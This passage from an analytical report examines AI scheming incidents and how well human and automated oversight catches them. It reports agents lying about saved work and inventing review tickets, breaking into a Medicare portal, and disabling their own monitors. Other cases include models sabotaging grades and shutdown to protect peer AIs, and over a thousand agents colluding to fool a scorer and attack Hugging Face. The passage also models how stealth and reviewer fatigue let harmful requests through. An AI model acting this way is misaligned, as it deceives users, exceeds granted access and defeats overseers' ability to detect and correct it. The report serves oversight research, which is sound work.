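The team found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and the number that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. The growth in discussion of AI misbehaviour was therefore far too small to explain the rise in incidents.

Wider use of agents might explain much of the increase. Developers released several more agentic models and tools during those months, including OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents. If five times as many people give an agent access to their files, the number of incidents could rise fivefold without any model becoming more likely to scheme. Researchers would need the total number of interactions to tell these explanations apart, and posts on X can't provide that. People may also have become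 more likely to include good evidence in their complaints.

#### What harm the agents did

Some agents lied about their work. One, running on Claude Opus 4.6, told a user that it had saved some files to disk, and repeated the claim when the user asked twice. It had kept them only in its working context, and the user lost the data when the software condensed that context. The chatbot Grok told a user over several months that human teams were reviewing suggested edits to Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia. It made up ticket numbers and deadlines for a review process that did not exist, or that it at least had no access to. This deception took no particular skill, because the user couldn't see inside the company.

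The larger losses look more like bad judgement than scheming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted a production system that held two and a half years of student submissions. Kiro, a coding agent used inside Amazon's cloud business, decided to delete and recreate an environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think a poor grasp of instructions or consequences may explain such cases better than a covert goal does. The gravest harm they mention is a murder-suicide that a lawsuit alleges is linked to a chatbot, and they call it a less straightforward example of harm from scheming.

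The clearest deceptions in this collection did fairly little damage, and scheming probably did not cause the most harmful incidents. The team found no catastrophic case, and most of the harms were small or easy to reverse. This somewhat supports the view that severe harm takes more than clumsy scheming. But most of the agents worked on code and data, where backups are common, so the mild results may be due as much to what the agents could access as to their lack of skill. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect the same behaviour to do much more harm once agents have access to critical infrastructure.

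#### What the posts leave out

People chose to post these incidents, and those who post about AI on X are disproportionately technology workers and enthusiasts. A bank employee whose agent misbehaved may not be free to publish the transcript. Some screenshots could also be fake, although the scoring rules penalize posts that look like promotion or jokes.

A more serious problem is that the collection includes only incidents that somebody noticed. If an AI schemed skillfully, its victims wouldn't notice and would have nothing to post. The collection therefore can't establish that harmful scheming is usually clumsy.

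Many clumsy actions will be missing for the same reason. If the charity's staff never open the rejected applications, they will not complain on X about the agent that sorted them. The true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than 698, and the missing ones include those that left visible traces nobody read. Researchers can find such cases only by searching the logs.

### Twelve weeks at the Medicare portal

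OpenAI found one of these cases in its own records. In June 2026, one of its agents obtained non-public files from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of messages that the government released in November. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had the task of researching medical spending. After it failed to get non-public data from another government body, it broke into the portal.

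Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the portal kept refusing the agent and that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Neither account mentions any attempt by the agent to hide what it did, or any aim beyond its research question. On that evidence it was not scheming. But the case does give unusually precise figures for how long an undisguised action can go unnoticed:

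| Period, in Australian time | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach on 19 June until OpenAI had recorded it, by 12 August | At most 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From then until the agency saw the email on 11 September | 1.5 days |
| From then until the agency took the portal offline on 15 September | 4 days |

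(Reports that date the breach to 18 June are using American time.)

Apparently nobody was monitoring the agent during the first 54 days. It had left a record, but OpenAI read it only because the attack on Hugging Face in July had prompted a review of past activity. Without that unrelated incident, the breach could have gone unnoticed for much longer. Services Australia had not raised the alarm either, so more stealth would have gained the agent very little.

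The next 29 days of delay came after OpenAI had detected the breach. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said that it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI could restrain its own agent from August, but only Services Australia could repair the portal, and the agency didn't learn of the breach until twelve weeks after it happened. In the meantime, anyone else who found the same weakness could presumably have used it.

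The agency accounted for the last five and a half days of the delay. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw the email on a Friday afternoon, began to verify it on Monday, confirmed the weakness on Tuesday and took the portal offline that evening. This was reasonably quick for an incident that the agency rated as low impact, but it would have been slow if the agent had still been active.

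The harm was small. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The portal was an old system, and the agency probably guards patient records more closely, so an attack on those records might not have gone unnoticed for eight weeks. The case is good evidence that a clumsy action can escape notice for a long time, but it is not evidence that such an action can do severe harm.

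### What else was in the logs

The Medicare breach was one of many discoveries. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs, according to the government documents. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, says that OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organisations and expects the review to take several months. In some cases agents had used exposed passwords to enter online services, and in others they had got past paywalls or reached internal parts of websites.

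Agents had also uploaded 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. Parekh writes that OpenAI removed most of the images but could not notify the people concerned. The leak was small, but OpenAI can't fully undo it.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Some came from tests in which staff tried to make the models misbehave, and an incident need not have harmed anyone. Incidents may also be very rare as a share of all runs, but if one run in a million went wrong, two billion runs would contain two thousand failures, far more than anyone would find by chance.

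OpenAI could carry out this review only because it had kept its agents' logs. The logs made it possible to find the breaches and warn the victims, but only months later.

### Whether better monitoring will close the gap

If the problem is that nobody reads the logs, an obvious solution is to have a program read them. On this view, unmonitored agents cause harm because companies adopted agents faster than monitoring, and the harm should fade as monitoring catches up.

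Much of the evidence supports this. A thousand moderate alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can handle. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or evaluation, and whenever its most capable models use tools at all. According to Mediafax's *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei*, the company says the cases it disclosed in late September, including the leaked images, happened before it introduced new safeguards, which was more than a month before the disclosure.

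Detection has also become much faster. On 20 September, an agent in training got past its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged this in about 15 minutes, whereas the Medicare breach took up to 54 days to detect.

The run continued for about two and a half hours, even though Mediafax reports that a person began examining it three minutes after the alert. About nine-tenths of the delay came after detection, so perfect monitoring would have shortened it by only a quarter of an hour. Under the rule OpenAI had announced in August, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Either staff applied the rule very late, or nobody had classed the alert as severe enough for the rule to apply.

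Some evidence supports the second explanation. OpenAI found other cases of the same kind that its monitor had rated as less serious than it should have. In some, the agent had not obtained the information it was looking for, and the person or system assessing the alert took this as a sign that the agent had never got out. Reviewing seven alerts a day is enough only if the monitor includes the right cases among them.

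Monitoring also has to stay on. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened their own monitoring during routine work, for reasons it could not yet explain, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring off. An operator who lets agents set up new software therefore also lets them affect which activity is monitored, and may still believe that it monitors everything.

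Monitoring is also expensive for some companies. OpenAI says that its work on security and alignment since July has come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", although monitoring was only one part of that work. A small firm could buy a program that checks its agents' logs, but it would also need someone available to respond to alerts at any hour. The program could block suspicious actions automatically, but it would also stop some legitimate work.

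Delays in telling victims should be easier to reduce. According to a news report quoted in the Australian emails, OpenAI had promised to disclose incidents within six business days if they were ready, and within twelve if they needed a minor investigation. Twelve business days is a little over two weeks, and OpenAI took about twice that long to report the Medicare breach after recording it.

The reply is probably right about any one deployment, once its operator has seen the danger. But companies keep putting agents to new uses, and each use starts without monitoring unless someone thinks to include it. OpenAI had capable monitors before July but extended them to its security evaluations only after agents in those evaluations had attacked another company. An operator who waits for an incident before extending monitoring has no protection against the first one, which could do irreversible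 harm.

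## Operators who trust the AI or approve its actions by routine

An operator can require a person's approval for every action an agent takes and still have very little oversight. The person may approve requests without reading them, or may read them and assume that the AI knows best. Coverage is then complete on paper, but q, the chance that a checker recognises a harmful act in front of them, can be low. The earlier calculations used an assumed q of 95% for a clumsy agent, but people who approve agents' requests all day seem to do far worse.

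### Why people approve without reading

Suppose a coding agent asks an engineer for permission before it runs each command, and makes 400 requests a day. If she spends 30 seconds judging each one, she needs 3 hours and 20 minutes, over 40% of an eight-hour day. She probably started using the agent to save time, so she will look for a way to spend less time on its requests.

Careful reading would also rarely catch a harmful request. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, she will see about one every 25 working days, after more than 80 hours of reading. Approving every request is correct 99.99% of the time, so she can't tell from ordinary experience that she has stopped checking.

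*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, cites research showing that people pay less attention to a computer warning the more often they see it. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said there was "no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". In the same study's survey, 47.7% of respondents believed they read the requests carefully.

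Even a user who reads an approval request carefully may not learn much about what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files (a few reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run a script looks equally routine whatever the script contains.

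### How often users approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Nearly all the requests are probably harmless, so this rate does not prove that users are careless. A user who read every request might approve even more than 97%.

Anthropic thinks the rate suggests reflexive clicking, partly because the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. Those rejections show that users are willing to say no, but they may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the contrast is weak evidence about how well they spot danger.

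Many users have chosen to see fewer approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. About 62% had bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. In those sessions, users can't catch a harmful action at the approval step and have to notice the harm some other way.

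Experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder reports figures from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier study of the same product. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is a reasonable way to supervise an agent whose mistakes build up slowly, but it doesn't prevent the damage from a single command that deletes a database.

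### Whether people notice a dangerous request

To measure how much attention people pay to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved.

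Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after seeing 50 or more prompts. The engineer with 400 requests a day would reach her fiftieth prompt after about an hour.

With these values of q, a clumsy agent's chance of getting all its harmful requests approved is as follows:

| Harmful requests | Checker recognises 95% | Checker recognises 13.6% | Checker recognises 5% |
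|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 86% | 95% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 23% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.6% |

Like the earlier formula, the table treats each check as independent, so its figures for repeated requests are probably too low for a user who has stopped reading.

The 13.6% figure may not apply to ordinary users. Anthropic published the experiment to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated check, and the testers had no stake in the code. A developer whose own files were at risk might look more carefully. On the other hand, the commands were clearly dangerous, and people would presumably do worse with less obvious ones. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to attribute to the testers' lack of a stake, because they had equally little at stake throughout.

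Dangerous requests come up in real work. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude, asked to set up read-only access to billing, tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped it. A person who had already approved hundreds of requests that day could easily have seen the word "billing" and approved it.

### Approval of finished code

People also approve the code that agents write, usually after the agent has finished. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer commented in a smaller share of reviews as the volume of code grew. Among the 564 of the study's 802 developers who were active in at least three months, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, while the number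 they approved without comment roughly doubled.

Reversals per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold, so engineers did not have to undo a larger share of the code. Developers also did not rush to repair what AI had written. In the two weeks after submitting an AI-authored change, they were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The share of pull requests that developers merged into the product fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat.

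These figures are evidence against frequent visible bugs, but they could not reveal rare sabotage. If one change in 10,000 had contained a deliberate flaw, there would have been about 20 among the 196,212 that He and colleagues examined. Even if engineers had found and reversed every one, the reversal rate would have risen by only 0.01 percentage points. The merge rate is even less informative about careless approval, since it would stay high if reviewers approved everything without checking it. He and colleagues say that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

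*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) offers more direct evidence that repetition reduces scrutiny. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines, although the code changes had not become smaller. Approval of code by humans fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The study attributes the shift to experience rather than to the date, which counts against the explanation that agents were improving. But some reviewers may have correctly learned which agents they could rely on, and the rise in approvals does not show that they approved anything harmful.

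The pattern matters most at companies that build AI, where a flaw could affect later models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few prolific AI users cause most of it. Contributors classed as "fleet operators" had the lowest review rate, at under 30%. But only about half of that group's code was reviewed in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI can't account for the whole shortfall.

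Other studies of open-source projects have mixed results. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that a person and an AI wrote together closed without any explicit review, and those from people with little responsibility for the code went through faster than those from core members. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that the work of four out of five agents drew more comments than human work did, although developers merged it slightly faster on average. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier reports that developers merge AI-written changes less often than human ones. Reviewers therefore do not approve everything an AI submits. However, an open-source maintainer often has no deadline and no reason to trust the submitter, whereas an employee usually has both.

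### Automation bias

People who take the time to read an AI's output may still defer to it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine produces without adequate checking. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied this bias in simulated cockpits in the 1990s.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants a very reliable but imperfect computer aid that watched the instruments and recommended actions. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring than those who had it. Those with the aid made errors of omission, missing problems because the aid did not flag them, and errors of commission, following its advice even when it contradicted other instruments that they knew to be accurate.

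Operators who trust the AI or approve its actions by routine could help a clumsy schemer. If its summary leaves out a harmful action, they may assume that nothing went wrong, and if it recommends a harmful action, they may assume that it has good reasons.

Trusting a machine is often sensible. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), a founding paper in the field, uses "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting automation that would have helped. A reviewer who second-guessed every correct suggestion would waste a good tool. But people base their trust on ordinary cases, and a scheming AI can behave well in all of those. It fails where failing serves its goal, unlike a reliable cockpit aid, whose failures are more or less random.

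### What a sabotaging adviser achieved

The hiring test by Phuong and colleagues measures how far people follow a language model that is trying to mislead them. Participants chose the better qualified of two job applicants. Some had no assistant, some had a neutral one, and others had one with secret instructions to steer them to the weaker applicant without arousing suspicion. The assistant was Gemini 2.5 Flash (a small, fast model), the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, or a human researcher.

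| Assistant | Participants | Chose the weaker applicant | Suspected the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% or less | not applicable |
| Neutral Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 | 3% or less | 3% or less |
| Human saboteur | 34 | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as saboteur | 109 | 46% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as saboteur | 53 | 56% | 32% |

The first two rows show that the choice was easy. With no assistant or a neutral one, 97% of participants picked the better applicant and suspected nothing. In the other groups, the advice led roughly a third to a half of participants to get the same decision wrong.

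The comparison between the two Gemini models is the most relevant to stealth. Flash aroused suspicion about twice as often as Pro, yet it misled at least as many people. In another stealth test, it was also about half as good as Pro at getting forbidden information past an attentive monitor. Flash was therefore worse at hiding but no worse at causing the bad decision. The differences between the assistants were not statistically significant, so the results don't show that Flash is the better saboteur.

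Phuong and colleagues had not expected the models to sway people so easily. After reading the transcripts, they concluded that the models had not used sophisticated strategies and still made blatant mistakes. They think that people under time pressure are surprisingly easy to influence, and that AI assistants have the advantage of being fast and well informed.

Suspicion helped, but it did not fully protect people. About a third of those who grew suspicious of Flash still chose the weaker applicant, compared with about two-thirds of the others. The groups were small, and some people may have become suspicious because they had already worked out the right answer.

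The test does not show that the same thing would happen in a real company. The participants would never have to work with the person they chose, and a hiring manager could take more time or ask a colleague. The harm from one poor appointment is modest. An official who relied on similar advice about a power grid could do much more damage, but more people would probably check the advice.

### Whether trust replaces stealth

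Trust could make stealth unnecessary, or it could just reduce the amount that a schemer needs. To separate these, let a be the chance that a reviewer pays real attention to an act, and s the chance that an attentive reviewer recognises it as harmful. Then

q = a × s

An agent's skill at disguising its actions lowers s. Operators' trust and fatigue lower a, even if the agent does nothing.

If attentive testers would have recognised practically all of Anthropic's dangerous commands, then a was about 14% in that experiment. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that s is 95% for a clumsy agent and 30% for a stealthy one. The chance of getting harmful requests approved is then:

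| | Clumsy agent | Stealthy agent |
|---|---|---|
| One request, full attention | 5% | 70% |
| One request, 14% attention | 87% | 96% |
| Ten requests, 14% attention | 24% | 65% |

Stealth raises the agent's chance of success on a single request by 65 percentage points when the reviewer is attentive, but by only 9 when the reviewer is inattentive. Over ten requests, it adds 41 points even with an inattentive reviewer, so an agent with a longer plan still benefits a great deal from stealth. Trust makes stealth completely unnecessary only when attention, a, is zero, as when a user has switched approvals off.

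Advice is somewhat different because it has no effect unless the person reads it, so a sabotaging adviser needs at least enough stealth to seem helpful. Phuong and colleagues report that about 12% of the human saboteurs' attempts failed because participants caught them lying. The hiring test suggests that only a little stealth is needed, since models that made blatant mistakes often succeeded.

A clumsy schemer that relies on its operators' trust will probably lose that trust the first time they catch it. This is a serious obstacle to a plan that needs months of access, but a smaller one if the first harmful act does most of the damage.

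Phuong and colleagues argue that appearing trustworthy while doing harm would take significant stealth. That is plausible for an agent that does harm every week, but an agent whose goal conflicts with its operator's only in rare situations can earn trust just by doing its job. Suppose an agent would sabotage work only if it was on a rival model, and its company starts such a project after using the agent for a year. By then, the agent has a year-long record of honest work, and its reviewers may have stopped reading what it produces.

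*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* similarly lists automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure among the reasons why DeepMind should not rely on human oversight as it does. These weaknesses also affect the supervision of employees, and companies mostly survive even though people approve trusted colleagues' code with little checking. That would answer the criticism if people checked AIs and colleagues equally badly. But in *Habituation at the Gate*, approval of agents' code rose with experience while approval of human code fell. Colleagues also ask for permission far less often than an agent, which might ask 400 times a day.

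### People who do check

Some people look carefully and refuse. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access and switching off the developers' usual safeguards against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, spread across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

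In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer became suspicious and refused. A member of the public who distrusted the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American reports that AISI called this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person by an agent that had not been specifically instructed to deceive.

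This is the best single piece of evidence in this area that harmful scheming needs real skill. The agent made a sustained effort to deceive one attentive maintainer and failed. It may not have been scheming in the strict sense, because it was trying to complete the exercise AISI had set, and AISI is not certain when, or whether, it understood that it was dealing with real people. But a schemer of the same ability would have had to deceive the same maintainer.

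The maintainer, however, was in a very different position from an engineer approving her own agent's commands. The code came from strangers, so the maintainer had no history of good work to rely on, and the pressure to accept it may have looked odd. The matplotlib maintainer who turned down an agent's change was in a similar position. People are probably much more careful when an unknown outsider wants something from them than when they are using a tool that has worked well for them all year.

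AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent, so it does not treat the outcome as proof that its defences worked. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's own staff learned of it on 28 July, after general security monitoring flagged unusual network traffic, and they stopped all the runs within about an hour of being alerted.

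### What might restore real review

Cockpit research gives some idea of how much training people to check an AI's actions would help. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, and that two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone. *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), by the same group, reports better results from making participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The participants in these studies were watching instruments in a simulator, and it is uncertain how well the findings apply to someone approving an agent's commands. They do suggest that a yearly course and a second signature would achieve less than a company might hope, especially against an agent that leaves things out.

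There is a little evidence that slowing decisions down helps. The delay that Phuong and colleagues added to Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies reduced undetected sabotage, but only from 43% of attempts to about 35%. Slowing down approval prompts could easily backfire. If the engineer saw 400 prompts a day and each took ten seconds longer to dismiss, she would lose more than an hour a day and have a stronger reason to switch the prompts off.

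Asking people for approval less often seems more promising. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks the rest. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, it blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected only six that auto mode had allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total blocked only to 943, or 89.6%.

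Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not clearly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users may choose manual approval for riskier work, and an AI model graded the harm. Apollo Research tested auto mode with artificial attacks designed to get past it. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. An operator who adopts such a check relies on one AI to supervise another, which is safe only to the extent that the two are independent. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

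Operators can also limit what an agent can do without approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that 98.1% of surveyed practitioners were more comfortable with requests only to read data, and several interviewees preferred to confine agents to a particular folder. If an agent can work freely in a space where it can't do lasting harm, it needs approval only to act outside that space, and those requests may be rare enough for someone to read.

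Checking a sample of requests takes little time, but its effectiveness depends on which requests are chosen. If the engineer picks 40 of her 400 requests at random and studies each for 30 seconds, she spends 20 minutes. Even if she recognises 95% of the harmful requests she studies, she has only a 9.5% chance of catching any given harmful request, which is worse than Anthropic's bored testers managed. If she can instead identify the 20 requests that could do irreversible damage, she can study them all in 10 minutes and catch 95% of the harmful ones among them. Random samples are more useful for catching an agent that misbehaves repeatedly, or for estimating afterwards how many harmful requests were approved.

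For code, he and colleagues similarly advise companies to set targets for the depth of review as well as for output, decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. They did not test this advice, and a target for depth could lead reviewers to write more comments without thinking harder about the code.

An operator could measure the result with Anthropic's method, by occasionally mixing harmless but dangerous-looking requests in with the real ones and counting how many its reviewers refuse. Airports do this with baggage screeners, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags. The count would give the operator an estimate of q for its own staff, on the kind of request they see. The tests might also keep reviewers alert, since knowing that some requests are tests gives them a reason to read each one.

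## Collusion among instances of a model

An operator who can't read everything an agent does may have a second AI check it, and an operator with too much work for one agent may run hundreds of copies. Both arrangements make collusion possible, which is cooperation among AI instances towards an end their operators did not sanction. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and context. Collusion could undermine the DeepMind premise, because an agent may not need an ability itself if other instances compensate for its absence.

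### Three forms of collusion

The most obvious form of collusion is open communication, in which agents exchange messages that anyone with access could read. Suppose an agent in an accounts department discovers that nobody reviews payments under $500 and posts this where other agents can see it. Those agents now know about a gap in their oversight that they might never have found alone, so the shared discovery can replace situational awareness of their own.

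Copies of a model can also coordinate without communicating, since they share inclinations and may all act the same way in the same situation. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which simple learning programs came to collude without any explicit channel, and other work suggesting that such collusion may come from incomplete exploration rather than sophistication.

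Copies of a model might make up for a lack of skill by coordinating silently. Suppose each of 200 copies tries once to get a harmful change past a reviewer, with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. But a failure can end the attempts. If the copies try one after another, and each attempt has a 10% chance of exposing them all, they have only about a 9% chance of succeeding before someone stops them. If all 200 try in one afternoon, before anybody reacts, the chance is about 87% again.

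In the remaining form of collusion, an AI reviewer is lenient towards the AI it checks. An agent doesn't need to hide a harmful action from a reviewer that will let it through anyway. The reviewer may be lenient deliberately, or it may just have the same blind spots as the agent. Shared blind spots are not strictly collusion, because they involve no cooperation, but they have the same effect.

### Reviewers that miss the same things

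Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful changes. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they always miss the same changes, the second reviewer catches nothing extra, and together they still miss 10%.

Most pairs are probably somewhere in between. If each reviewer misses a share m, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

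With m at 10%, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Harmful changes that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.25 more than triples the number of harmful changes that get through. Each reviewer misses 10% of them in every row, so an operator who tests the two separately can't tell which row applies. The operator has to show both reviewers the same harmful changes and count how many get past both.

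Failures are probably highly correlated when a copy of a model reviews that model's work. If the model accepts a shortcut when writing code, the copy will probably accept it too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists correlated failures as one way AIs differ from human staff. A model from another developer should be somewhat more independent, although developers train their models on much of the same text. A fixed rule that blocks every deletion will stop some useful ones, but no argument from an agent can change the outcome.

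### Reviewers that protect other AIs

Some models also treat other AIs leniently even when they seem to know they shouldn't. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They told each model about its past dealings with another AI but never told it to protect that AI. All eight models sometimes protected it anyway, by introducing deliberate errors into their answers, disabling shutdown processes, or trying to copy the other AI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. Models did this even for AIs they recognised as uncooperative, though it was more common with cooperative ones. The highest rate was 99%.

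Some models in the experiments had to grade other AIs. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that in some cases the grader appeared to score accurately when it thought people were monitoring it, and fudged the scores when it thought they were not. The AI under review then needs no stealth, but the grader does, because it has to judge when people are watching.

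*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the same models, confirmed the main findings but casts doubt on explaining them as solidarity among AIs. The models protected a human employee who might be fired about as often as an AI that might be shut down, with no significant difference. They may just be reluctant to see a colleague removed. That makes a conspiracy of AIs less plausible, but the same reluctance would still be a problem for an operator who relies on an AI to review other AIs.

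Neither study shows how often a reviewer would do this in ordinary work, and there is evidence that AI reviewers can be strict. In preliminary tests, OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer on records of the Hugging Face attack and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published its technical report on the attack on 26 August 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published a separate account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three had spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

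On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to obtain a secret code, called a flag. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they all had access to an internal server that supplied software packages. On 8 July, some agents began leaving each other messages on the server. Three hours after the first message on what became the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

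By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

#### What the agents wanted

The apparent motive was to cheat on the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Many agents concluded that their tasks were impossible and looked for another way to pass.

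Within hours the agents had worked out what the flags must be. They did not simply submit them, because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had obtained a flag in the wrong way. They spent days trying to find out how to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's scorer did not read these records, so the agents could have had perfect scores on the first evening.

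The agents were interested in Hugging Face mainly because they might find information about the scorer there. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to make the company's servers reveal data they should not have, and hundreds of other agents stopped what they were doing to join in. In an AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 21 in helping their peers. Wijk and colleagues did not check these classifications in detail.

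#### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI had several opportunities to notice that its agents were communicating:

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent in training using an earlier message board | Use of the board continued |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents using a board | Let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic made the package server unavailable | Took the server offline, then resumed on 7 July with a new one |
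| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the evaluations and investigated |

On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with an outside company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. OpenAI had taken nine days to connect the main break-in, on 11 July, with its own agents, and the decisive alert was about something else that agents were doing.

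The attack had mostly ended by then, partly through luck. A large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some unrelated process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the others on 13 July.

#### How skilled and how hidden it was

The hacking took great skill, including discovering previously unknown vulnerabilities, so the incident is not evidence that agents with little technical ability could do the same by working together.

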